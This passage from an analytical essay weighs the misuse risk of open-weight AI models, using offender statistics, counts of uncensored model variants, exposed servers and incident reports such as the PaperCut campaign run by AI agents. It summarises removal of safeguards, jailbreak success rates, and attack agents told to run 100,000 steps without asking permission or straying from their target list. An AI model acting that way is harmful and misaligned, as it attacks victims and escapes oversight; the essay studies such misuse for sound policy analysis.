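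High-rate offenders were hard to identify. Greenwood and Turner (1987), in *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, found that arrest rates alone could not accurately identify them, even in retrospect. A man with many arrests may commit a lot of crimes, or he may just get caught more often. A later test of the original scale on 2,188 California prisoners found that it performed too poorly to be used for sentencing.

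California and other states then adopted "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders without trying to predict anything. Falk and colleagues say the effect of these laws is hard to determine. They suggest that one weakness was that the laws covered nonviolent crimes, which made the targeted group too large to receive much treatment. They argue that a rule limited to violent crime would reach a much smaller group.

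But a rule that applies only after a third conviction cannot prevent the first three. Falk and colleagues calculate that 53% of violent convictions would have been prevented if every violent career had ended after the third conviction. That figure is too high because it includes the first three convictions of everyone who went on to a fourth. The next table uses their data but counts only the convictions that came after the cut-off.

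| Violent careers end after | People affected | Share of population | Convictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st conviction | 93,642 | 3.9% | 60% |
| 2nd conviction | 41,257 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 3rd conviction | 24,342 | 1.0% | 32% |
| 5th conviction | 11,696 | 0.5% | 20% |
| 10th conviction | 3,487 | 0.15% | 8% |

Although 1% of the population was responsible for 63% of convictions, even a perfect way of stopping people at their third conviction would thus have prevented only about half that share. Preventing more would require intervening earlier, including with many people who would never have offended again. After a first violent conviction, 56% of these Swedes had no second one.

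Prediction has improved since the 1980s. Sherman (2012) acknowledges that earlier attempts to identify the most dangerous offenders were disappointing but points to advances in forecasting. His earlier article, *The power few*, describes a statistical model for Philadelphia's probation department that forecast murder charges up to 52 times as accurately as random selection. The department supervised more than 50,000 people, and just under one in 1,000 of them faced a murder charge in a given year. If "52 times as accurately" means that the people the model flagged were 52 times as likely as average to be charged, only about 5% of those flagged would be charged within a year. Sherman proposes offering the flagged group therapy and closer supervision instead of longer sentences, so that wrongly flagging someone does them less harm.

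The provider of a hosted model faces the same problem, and a larger benign majority makes it worse. If a service has 100 million users, 0.1% of them malicious, and its monitoring system flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of benign ones, it will flag 90,000 malicious users and 999,000 benign ones. Only about one in twelve flagged users would be malicious. If 1% of all users were malicious, nearly one in two flagged users would be.

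The provider can do better by waiting for repeated flags. If its mistakes were independent, only about 100 benign users would be flagged three times out of three, compared with 73% of malicious ones. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same benign users, such as security staff whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Waiting also has the drawback shown in the Swedish table, because malicious users have made three attempts by then. A sensible provider would probably respond in stages, perhaps by asking for proof of identity after the first flag and closing the account only after several, but a publisher of open weights can't do either.

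### Replacement, and users nobody can ban

Removing an offender prevents crime only if nobody else takes over, which depends on the crime. Nobody replaces a man who assaults people when drunk after he goes to prison, but other sellers can take over the customers of a drug dealer, or of someone who sells stolen card numbers or ready-made scam kits. If the most active 10% of offenders commit 41% of the crime and others take over half of what they did, removing them all cuts crime by only about 20%.

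Banning someone from a hosted model is also much weaker than imprisonment, because it removes one tool and leaves the person free. A banned fraudster can open an account under another name, move to a competitor or download an open-weight model. The better the open models are, the less a ban achieves. An open release, which has no controls of its own, can therefore also weaken the controls on hosted services. This effect will be greatest for persistent offenders, who have the most reason to switch.

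Supporters of open release can fairly reply that others besides the model's developer can stop a criminal. A fraudster who writes messages on a home computer must still send them and receive money, and often needs a fake website. Email services, banks, payment firms and web hosts can cut that person off without knowing which model wrote the messages, and the police can make an arrest. Because they respond to the fraud itself, they are also less likely than a model provider to mistake a security researcher for a criminal.

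Action against a supplier can have large effects when many criminals depend on it. In November 2008, network operators disconnected McColo, a Californian web host that several large spam operations relied on, and the volume of spam worldwide fell by more than half almost at once. It recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts.

These other controls work best for crimes that need continuing contact with banks, hosts or victims, which includes most fraud. They are much less useful against someone who makes sexual images of a classmate and shares them in a private chat, because no payment or website is involved and the victim may not find out for months. They also usually act later than a model provider could, after the message has been sent or the money has moved.

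Acting against known offenders may not help at all to prevent a catastrophe, because the methods in this section depend on people revealing themselves through earlier, smaller crimes. Someone planning a single attack with a pathogen may have no criminal record, and the attack itself might be the first offence the authorities could detect. If the attacker uses an open model, there are no provider's logs to search, so the preparations can be noticed only by people who sell the materials or happen to know the attacker.

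## What is known about who uses open models, and for what

Nobody seems to have directly measured what fraction of an open-weight model's users are benign. Researchers have instead counted things that are easier to observe, such as downloads, altered copies of models, servers left open to the internet and survey answers. These counts all give some evidence about the benign share, but any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten.

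### Why nobody has a direct figure

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) explains that Hugging Face counts downloads per repository (a model's page and its files), not per person. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again for every new machine, so one developer can account for many downloads.

Download counts can also greatly understate the number of users. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users to two uncensored models. The operator had to download each model only once to serve all of these users.

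Researchers have no logs of private use to study. Even complete logs would not establish what users intended, since a request for a convincing phishing email could come from a criminal or from a security team testing its own staff. Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. Lin and colleagues include erotic fiction and medical advice in their list of ten "malicious functionalities" of uncensored models.

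### Counting uncensored variants

In September 2025, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened their safeguards. The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads. The labels were mostly accurate. When tested, 20 of these models complied with an average of 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

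These repositories were about 0.4% of the 2 million models on the site. Their share of downloads was probably higher, at about 2% of the 2.2 billion that *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The two studies collected their data differently, so the 2% figure could easily be a few times too high or too low. A single popular model with its safeguards intact had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the uncensored variants together.

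Other counts cover different periods. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers repositories published over more than two years, while Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives the number on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to March 2025 | Text models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
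| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Text-model repositories found by keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repositories linked to the removal of safeguards, including copies | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as uncensored or similar | More than 6,500 |

The last number is the lowest, but the definitions differ and pages get deleted, so it doesn't show that uncensored models are disappearing. Two-thirds of the repositories that 10a Labs found were copies of other uncensored models, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Only 3,471 were originals. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the work, and about 338 a month appeared after that.

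Download totals depend even more on which models a study counts. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, four times Sokhansanj's figure. Nearly half of those downloads went to ten models, most of them unaltered general-purpose models. A student who downloaded one of these in 2023 was probably not looking for a model without safeguards.

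The developers' descriptions give some idea of what the variants are for. Lin and colleagues found that about 30% of the models were advertised for sexual or other adult role-play and 3.6% for offensive security (breaking into systems). They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, which shows that criminals are interested in them. But the descriptions show only how developers expected the models to be used, and a general-purpose uncensored model can help with fraud even if its description doesn't mention it.

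10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and called the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

The 25% figure is a share of programs, not of people. Most of the programs are obscure, with an average of about seven "stars" (GitHub's version of a bookmark) each. An AI model sorted them, and no human checked its accuracy. The malicious category was also broad, since it included content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails" as well as hacking and fraud. Only nine programs were dedicated malware generators. But criminals have little reason to publish their code, so the worst programs may be missing from the sample.

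### Honest reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse

The popularity of role-play and fiction suggests that many people use uncensored variants for stories with more sex or violence than mainstream models will write. Security testers want these variants because safeguards can't reliably distinguish their authorised work from crime, as Hugging Face's staff found during the July 2026 intrusion.

Makers of uncensored models defend them in similar terms. One developer, who calls refusals "censorship", told Stokel-Walker that his tool for removing them simply "turns a model into an answering machine". A start-up that sells an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 makes a narrower case. According to the Taiwanese news outlet Sun Media (2026), it offers the model for offensive security, testing AI agents and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The company's models still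 refuse to write sexual material about children or text about self-harm.

These defences are convincing about typical users but much less so about unusual ones. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between that and giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. He and the developers could both be right, because these models could attract most of the criminals who use AI and still have mainly honest users.

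Labels don't distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones. "Offensive security" is a legitimate profession, but the term also describes what someone breaking into computer systems needs. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but Stokel-Walker found that the site had removed one variant marketed for offensive hacking in October 2026 and left similar ones in place.

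### Image models made to depict real people

The purpose of an image model is easier to guess when someone has fine-tuned it to depict one particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 such variants on a popular site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. The variants came from 2,804 accounts. About half of these accounts had uploaded a single variant, and one had uploaded 975.

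The researchers then examined variants of two leading families of open image models on that site and on Hugging Face. In this smaller sample, 96% of the variants made to depict real people depicted women. These variants accounted for about 12% of downloads on the image-sharing site but only about 1% on Hugging Face. Differences in method explain some of this gap. The figures cover lifetime downloads on one site and monthly downloads on the other, and the sample from the image-sharing site included only small add-on files. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat either figure as the share for open image models in general.

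These downloads are also an uncertain measure of sexual abuse, because a fan might only want a picture of an actress in a spacesuit. She hasn't agreed to that either, but it harms her much less. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the 34,439 variants as "sexy" and only 0.2% as "nude". But the site bans sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have reason to hide a sexual purpose. The count also omits variants people make privately, which probably include many of those depicting classmates and former partners.

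### Servers left open to the internet

Another approach is to look for publicly accessible computers that are running open models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys did this for 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that they found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for using open models on one's own hardware.

The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Possible misuses included hacking, harassment, fraud and theft of personal data. Separately, at least 201 machines, or about 0.1%, used a standard "uncensored" prompt.

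The 7.5% figure is the closest thing to a measurement of how much open-model use is malicious, but it is a poor one. A prompt that could enable hacking might belong to a security tester. A machine may also have users other than its owner. Ollama has no built-in authentication, as *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out, so a spammer who finds an exposed machine can use it at the owner's expense, and the owner's harmless prompt would not reveal this. Careful criminals would not leave their own machines exposed. It is therefore hard to tell whether 7.5% is too high or too low.

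The sample is also uneven. More than a third of the machines appeared in only one observation, while 13% accounted for about 76% of all observations. The total of 175,108 counts each machine once, so a machine someone used to try out a model for an afternoon counts as much as one on which a business runs a model all year.

### What hosted services can reveal

Companies that host models can see far more. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models, published *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. The analysis found substantial use of open-weight models and much more creative role-play than many people had assumed. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that programming and role-play make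 up a larger share of use for open-weight models on the service than for closed ones.

This is good evidence of what people commonly use the models for but weak evidence of their intent, since "programming" covers both accounting software and malware. Tokens also measure volume, not the number of users, and one automated coding agent can use more of them than thousands of people who ask an occasional question. OpenRouter's customers also know that a company handles their requests. When Sokhansanj checked in October 2025, only one of the 529 models it offered was uncensored.

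Providers of hosted models also publish some enforcement figures, but it is hard to work out from them what share of users misuse the models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, but a network can be a few people or a large state operation. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI also sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users then, so about 0.015% of them were reported if each report concerned a different person. This estimate covers only one type of crime and only the cases that OpenAI noticed.

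Totals of banned accounts have similar problems, because a fraudster who has 50 accounts banned is counted 50 times and one who is never caught is not counted.

### The selection effect

Even a perfect measurement of how people use a hosted service might not apply to open models, because people choose which kind to use. Someone planning a crime has good reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors and that can't be taken away.

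Suppose that there are 100 million AI users and 0.1% of them are malicious. If half of the malicious users and 5% of the benign ones choose open models, and the rest use hosted services, about 1% of open-model users will be malicious, compared with 0.05% of hosted users. A researcher who applied the hosted share to open models would underestimate the malicious share by a factor of almost 20. These numbers are invented, but the size of the error depends on how much more often malicious users choose open models than benign users do.

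There is evidence that malicious users prefer open models when hosted models have strong safeguards and the task doesn't require a very capable model. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

For other crimes, the quality of the model matters too. *Malla* (2024), a study of AI services sold to criminals, found that some ran on open uncensored models and others on hosted ones. The hosted models it compared were better at writing malicious code and phishing emails, so criminals then had to choose between a better tool and a more private one. Open models now trail closed ones by only about half a year, so criminals give up less quality by choosing an open model, and the selection effect for hacking and fraud has probably grown.

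Benign users also choose open models, for reasons such as low cost and privacy, which partly offsets the rise in the share of users who are malicious.

### What people admit to

With surveys, researchers can ask people what they have done instead of guessing their intent from files. In 2024 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 1.8% admitted to conduct such as making or sharing sexual deepfakes. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, 2% admitted to making sexual deepfakes of other people. They had mostly learned about the tools through app stores, search engines and social media, so many may never have knowingly used an open-weight model, even if their app ran on one.

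These are shares of the public, not of AI users. If only a third of the people in the ten-country survey had ever used an image generator, 1.8% of everyone would be more than 5% of those who had. The answers may also undercount the behaviour, because some people won't admit to something shameful or illegal, or overcount it, because others tick the wrong box or answer as a joke. False reports matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. If one respondent in 100 reported it falsely, they would make up more than half of the 1.8%.

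Surveys that ask what people have heard about or suffered are even less useful for counting offenders. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. If one boy makes one image, hundreds of students at his school could answer yes.

Surveys are too small to rule out the rarest dangers. If researchers asked 16,000 people whether they would use AI to kill thousands, and everyone truthfully said no, the standard 95% upper limit on the share who would is 3 divided by the sample size, or about one in 5,300. In a population of 100 million users, that result would still be consistent with nearly 19,000 people who would do it.

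### Rough bounds

The table gives approximate fractions of users, calculated from these counts by using downloads, prompts and machines as proxies for people. This is a large assumption, and the true values could lie outside the ranges.

For sexual images, the upper figure is the share of downloads on the image-sharing site that went to variants depicting real people. The lower figure includes only the 14.5% of the 1% share on Hugging Face that uploaders might have tagged as "sexy". For hacking, the upper figure rests on two false assumptions: that everyone who downloads an uncensored variant is a hacker, which plainly overstates the number, and that nobody hacks with an ordinary model. The lower figure includes only the 3.6% of uncensored variants that advertise offensive security.

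In almost all of these ranges, the great majority of users are benign. But for fraud and other text-based harm, the range runs from 100,000 to 7.5 million malicious users among 100 million. So although the evidence supports the claim that most users mean well, it is far too weak to establish how many are malicious.

| Kind of harm | Rough malicious fraction of open-model users | Basis | Confidence |
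|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real adults | 0.2% to 12% of image-model users | Downloads and tags in Hawkins and colleagues | Low |
| Child sexual abuse material | Perhaps 0.01% or more, with no useful upper bound | OpenAI's reports from a hosted service, and the selection effect | Very low |
| Hacking and malware | 0.07% to 2% | Advertised uses in Lin and colleagues, and downloads in Sokhansanj | Very low |
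| Fraud, harassment and other text-based harm | 0.1% to 7.5% | Exposed machines in SentinelLABS, and system prompts in Carrier Management | Low |
| Mass-casualty attacks | Unknown | No survey or count could detect so few people | None |

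## Recorded harm from misuse of open models

Even an exact count of malicious users would not measure how much harm they do. The record so far is incomplete, but it includes an attacker who broke into hundreds of organisations within two days and very large numbers of ordinary people who used AI to make sexual images of others.

Evidence linking these harms to open-weight models ranges from suspicion that an offender used one to files or logs that prove it. Investigators hardly ever have evidence that the harm would have been clearly smaller without the model, which they would need to show that the model was necessary. Even when the model did matter, the offender may have used it through a company's servers, as many people do, and so benefited from that company's weak policing rather than from being able to download the weights.

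### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is a program that organisations use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 its maker disclosed two serious flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Four days later, another attacker set AI agents to work on the same flaws. The security company GreyNoise, which had tracked malicious activity from this attacker's server since early July, found that the campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 named organisations in 48 countries, counting Taiwan and Puerto Rico separately.

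Most of the break-ins did not get very far.

| How far the attacker got | Servers | Of which in education |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 204 |
| Collected login credentials | 280 | 129 |
| Collected deeper system or network secrets | 147 | 67 |
| Took full control of the network | 12 | 7 |

The last total may be slightly low, since GreyNoise's timeline places the first complete takeover in Australia but its country figures list none there. Schools and other educational bodies had 46% of the compromised servers, probably because many of them use PaperCut. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell access to other criminals. The recorded harm is the break-ins and stolen credentials, and nobody has published an estimate of the losses.

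The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in just under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They kept notes on what had failed and why, changed their tools and tried again. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on files the attacker had left exposed, concludes that AI contributed no new technique and mainly saved labour. A person who needed an hour for each server would take 11 weeks of full-time work to get through 440 servers, and many of the victims would have installed the fix by then.

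This may have been the work of one person, as people often say, but the evidence doesn't establish that. GreyNoise describes the attacker only as probably Russian-speaking. Blackpoint Cyber found notes that refer to a single "user" who instructed the agents and once interrupted them. In *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, another security company, Hunt.io, traced the exposed tools to one control server, but several people can share a server.

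The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on the list. GreyNoise thinks the agents strayed from their instructions. But Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker changed the list during the campaign, which might explain some of the 20.

The attacker very probably used an open-weight model. GreyNoise reports that the agents ran on "a DeepSeek model" through Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, but GreyNoise does not say which model it was, or whether the attacker ran it privately or paid for a hosted version. If it was hosted, the hosting company could have closed the attacker's account.

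Nobody has shown that the PaperCut attacker needed the model. Other attackers were already exploiting the same flaws, and criminals managed larger campaigns before AI agents existed. In 2023 a gang called Cl0p stole data from more than 2,000 organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. But Cl0p was well established, and the consultancy Kroll found signs that it had been experimenting with the flaw since 2021. The PaperCut attacker needed only hours, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the PaperCut flaws were already public. The model most likely let one person or a small team do work that used to take a larger team.

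The campaign is the clearest recorded example supporting the view that a few users determine the misuse risk, because the many harmless users of open models did not make the 395 organisations any safer.

### Other break-ins and malware

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another case, in which a Chinese-speaking hacker let an AI agent choose targets and attack them without further orders. UT Austin RSOC, the University of Texas's security centre, accurately titled its report on the case *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, but the agent did not get into any of the systems it attacked. Working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

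The agent used an open-weight DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own servers, so the hacker did not need the weights. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose the model with the fewest restrictions. The hacker had also tried Western models. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The confirmed harm did not depend on the model being open-weight, because a closed model with equally weak policing would have worked as well.

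Attackers can also combine open and hosted models. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used DeepSeek for the reasoning tasks that a safeguarded model would restrict and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out the work. An open model may therefore add risk by doing the small part of a job that a better hosted model refuses. Tests of individual models would miss this added risk.

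Some malware calls a model while running on a victim's computer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported a program called LAMEHUG, which used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate the commands it ran. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. LAMEHUG reached Qwen through a Hugging Face service, and its developer could have written such simple commands in advance, so this is another case in which attackers used an open-weight model but probably did not need it.

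A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The malware ran on the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. It had no victims, although early news coverage treated it as a criminal tool.

Hosted models have also been used in serious attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one that used Claude. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* says that a Chinese state-sponsored group aimed at about 30 targets. It also reports scepticism about Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work. Whatever the true percentage, attackers do not need open weights to run a campaign with AI agents. But Anthropic could detect this campaign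 and cut it off because it ran on Anthropic's own service.

### Hijacked AI servers

Benign users who leave their AI servers unprotected can unintentionally give attackers a free model. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like such a server. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that criminals sent it the complete instructions for an attack agent. They told the agent to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking permission, looking for new targets, stealing data and installing cryptocurrency-mining software.

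The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the study. Most were scans, attempts to use stolen access keys, or searches for exposed settings, so the figure is not a count of attacks or attackers. A hijacked server gives criminals free computing and protects them from account bans, since any ban would fall on the owner.

Symantec's decoy did not carry out the instructions, so this case shows only an attempted crime. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who used an exposed AI server to direct an agent against a real French shopping website, with instructions to keep going for more than 2,000 steps. It is unclear whether they got in. The criminals were also looking for companies' paid accounts with commercial models, so the role of open-weight models is only suspected. The suspicion is reasonable because people who run a model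 on their own server usually run an open one.

In the net-harm formula, b (loss averted) is negative for a hobbyist whose open server a criminal finds. If 1 million people ran their own models, 1% left them exposed, and criminals used a tenth of the exposed machines to do $5,000 of damage with each one, the harm would be $5 million, or $5 per benign user. These inputs are invented and the result is small, but more well-meaning users would increase this kind of harm.

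### Sexual images and their many makers

Sexual images made without consent follow a different pattern from hacking. In the Thorn survey, 2% of respondents said they had made sexual deepfakes of other people. If that rate holds for the roughly 34 million Americans aged 13 to 20, nearly 700,000 of them have done so.

Police figures from South Korea also suggest that there were many offenders with few victims each. After sexual deepfakes spread through Telegram groups, police counted about 1,200 cases in 2024 and identified 682 suspects, about 80% of them teenagers. That is fewer than two cases per suspect, although police had not solved every case and prolific offenders may be better at hiding.

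Stopping one attacker early would have prevented all 440 break-ins in the PaperCut campaign. By contrast, if the survey is roughly right, stopping the 100 most active makers of deepfakes in American schools would leave almost all of the others still making them. A small minority is responsible for this harm, but they are too numerous and too ordinary to be described as a few dangerous people.

It also casts doubt on the division of users into benign and malicious ones. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may never have broken a law before, may think of it as a joke, and would have been counted as a benign user a week earlier. The malicious fraction therefore depends partly on how easy and tempting the tool is to misuse. A tool can do a great deal of harm if 2% of ordinary people misuse it once, even if Howard is right that most people are not bad guys.

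Suppliers are more concentrated. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes and had drawn 200 million visits in six months. File-sharing sites are suppliers too. In June 2026 the news site Transformer reported on nudification tools hosted by Hugging Face. A few dozen programmers and website owners can supply millions of users, so action against suppliers may prevent far more abuse than their number suggests. It would not stop people who already have a model on their own computers.

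Nudification sites rarely disclose which model they use, so it is hard to tell how much of this abuse depends on open models. In a particular school case, the use of an open model is usually only suspected. Hosted services can cause the same harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. After a public outcry, X and xAI, the company behind Grok, restricted the feature, which they could do because Grok was a hosted service.

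### AI-made child sexual abuse imagery

The evidence that open weights matter is strongest for AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It classed 65% of them in the most severe category under British law. In an earlier study, the IWF found more than 20,000 AI-made images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 criminal.

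These figures include only the material the IWF found. The number of videos depends partly on where analysts looked, and one offender can make hundreds. Even so, the increase is too large for better searching to be the main explanation, especially since the tools for making realistic video improved so much over the same period.

The IWF's 2023 study found that offenders preferred open image models because they could run them privately, without a company noticing. In mid-2025, its analysts said that the makers of new AI-generated child sexual abuse videos appeared to be fine-tuning freely available models on real abuse material. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for this crime.

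There is good evidence that offenders used open models, and fairly good evidence that open weights made the harm worse. Open weights were not strictly necessary, as the Grok images show, but hosted services can detect and block this use, and most try to. Offenders would therefore have had a much harder time if no capable image model had been available to download. The harm also continues after the image is made, particularly when it depicts a real child.

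Another widely quoted set of figures is much less useful for measuring how often people make abuse images with AI. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Bloomberg reported in January 2026, however, that the vast majority of AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images while checking material for training its models. Those reports concern training data and are not evidence that anyone used AI to make the images.

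Nobody has published good figures on how many people make this imagery. They are presumably far fewer than the teenagers who have tried a nudification app, and a dedicated offender can produce thousands of images at home. A small number of people may therefore make much of it. Even so, a few arrests might not end the problem, because many people can use the same fine-tuned model once somebody shares it.

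### The forecast disaster

The most serious forecasts concern hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that such hacking capabilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global risks, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said that AI models that could dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

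People could then check these forecasts against the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues warned on 29 September that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. Simple techniques could get past those safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the people warning about them had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong. In a post that Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates to 6 October, he wrote that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and that the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous, but that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security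 incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than causing a sudden jump.

He had been less dismissive in the spring, when he acknowledged in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model with Mythos-level skills was a more nuanced case than earlier scares, which were about more hypothetical dangers.

In October there followed a run of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. On 30 October, Nathan Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted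 instability instead of collapse. He still expected society to muddle through, and noted that most of the trouble so far had affected companies running large digital products.

The events of October are a weak reason for Lambert to revise his view of open models. Disclosing a flaw is not an attack, and people who disclose one usually want it fixed. The Next Web reported that researchers had used hosted models from OpenAI and Google to find the PHP flaws. Lambert himself calls the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because it had so many thefts before AI. Nobody has shown that an open-weight model was involved in the Binance theft, so it is at most a suspected case.

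Lambert's original argument had another weakness. The warnings he quotes include neither a date nor a measure of harm, so they can't be falsified. Fasano and colleagues claimed that GLM-5.3 increased what attackers could do, which could be true even if no attacker had yet taken advantage of it. Lambert's argument was stronger against claims of imminent disaster. The PaperCut campaign, which took place a month before his post, is a partial counterexample to the idea that open models had changed little, but its agents ran on a DeepSeek model and it caused no visible social disruption.

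### Why missing evidence is ambiguous

If GLM-5.3 had been used in many serious attacks in its first month, the public might not have known. A security executive quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that an attacker who runs such a model locally can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Victims see stolen files or encrypted disks, which look much the same whether or not the attacker used AI.

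The known cases suggest that attribution depends heavily on luck. Press reports on PaperCut, such as Ticong's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (2026), appeared within ten days, but others took much longer.

| Case | Time from activity or discovery to public report | How the AI's role came to light |
|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG | About a week | The malware contained its requests to the model |
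| PaperCut | About 10 days | GreyNoise was watching the server, and the attacker left files exposed |
| Espionage with Claude | About 2 months | Anthropic saw the activity on its own service |
| Unit 42's hacker | 12 weeks | The hacker's AI agent accidentally published its own files |
| Symantec's decoy | 1 to 4 months | Criminals sent their instructions to the decoy |

An attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private machine and made no such mistakes would probably not appear in this table. The recorded cases are therefore biased towards careless attackers and those who used someone else's servers.

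Attackers may also need time to learn how to use a new model. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was not very good, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to match their ambitions. The danger could be exaggerated, or the harm seen in the first month after a model's release could be a poor guide to the harm in its second year. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicts that fine-tuned open models will be used for long-running romance and investment scams, among other things. A victim might not discover such a scam for months, and might never learn that they had been talking to a machine.

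The record can also exaggerate AI's role. Most of these reports come from companies that sell security products, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3. The PromptLock case shows how readily people believe that criminals have adopted a new tool. Investigators may also credit AI with work that an ordinary script could have done.

The strength of the evidence from a month with no known attacks depends mainly on how likely investigators are to trace an attack to the model. If they publicly trace half of all serious GLM-5.3 attacks within a month, and have traced none, the standard 95% upper limit on attacks that month is about six. If they trace only one in 20, the limit is about 60. After a year without a traced attack, at the same one-in-20 rate, the limit would fall to about five a month. The month with no known attacks was reasonable evidence against an immediate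 catastrophe, because people would have noticed one even without knowing which model caused it, but very weak evidence about the ordinary break-ins and frauds that make up most cybercrime.

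## Deterrence, effort and opportunity

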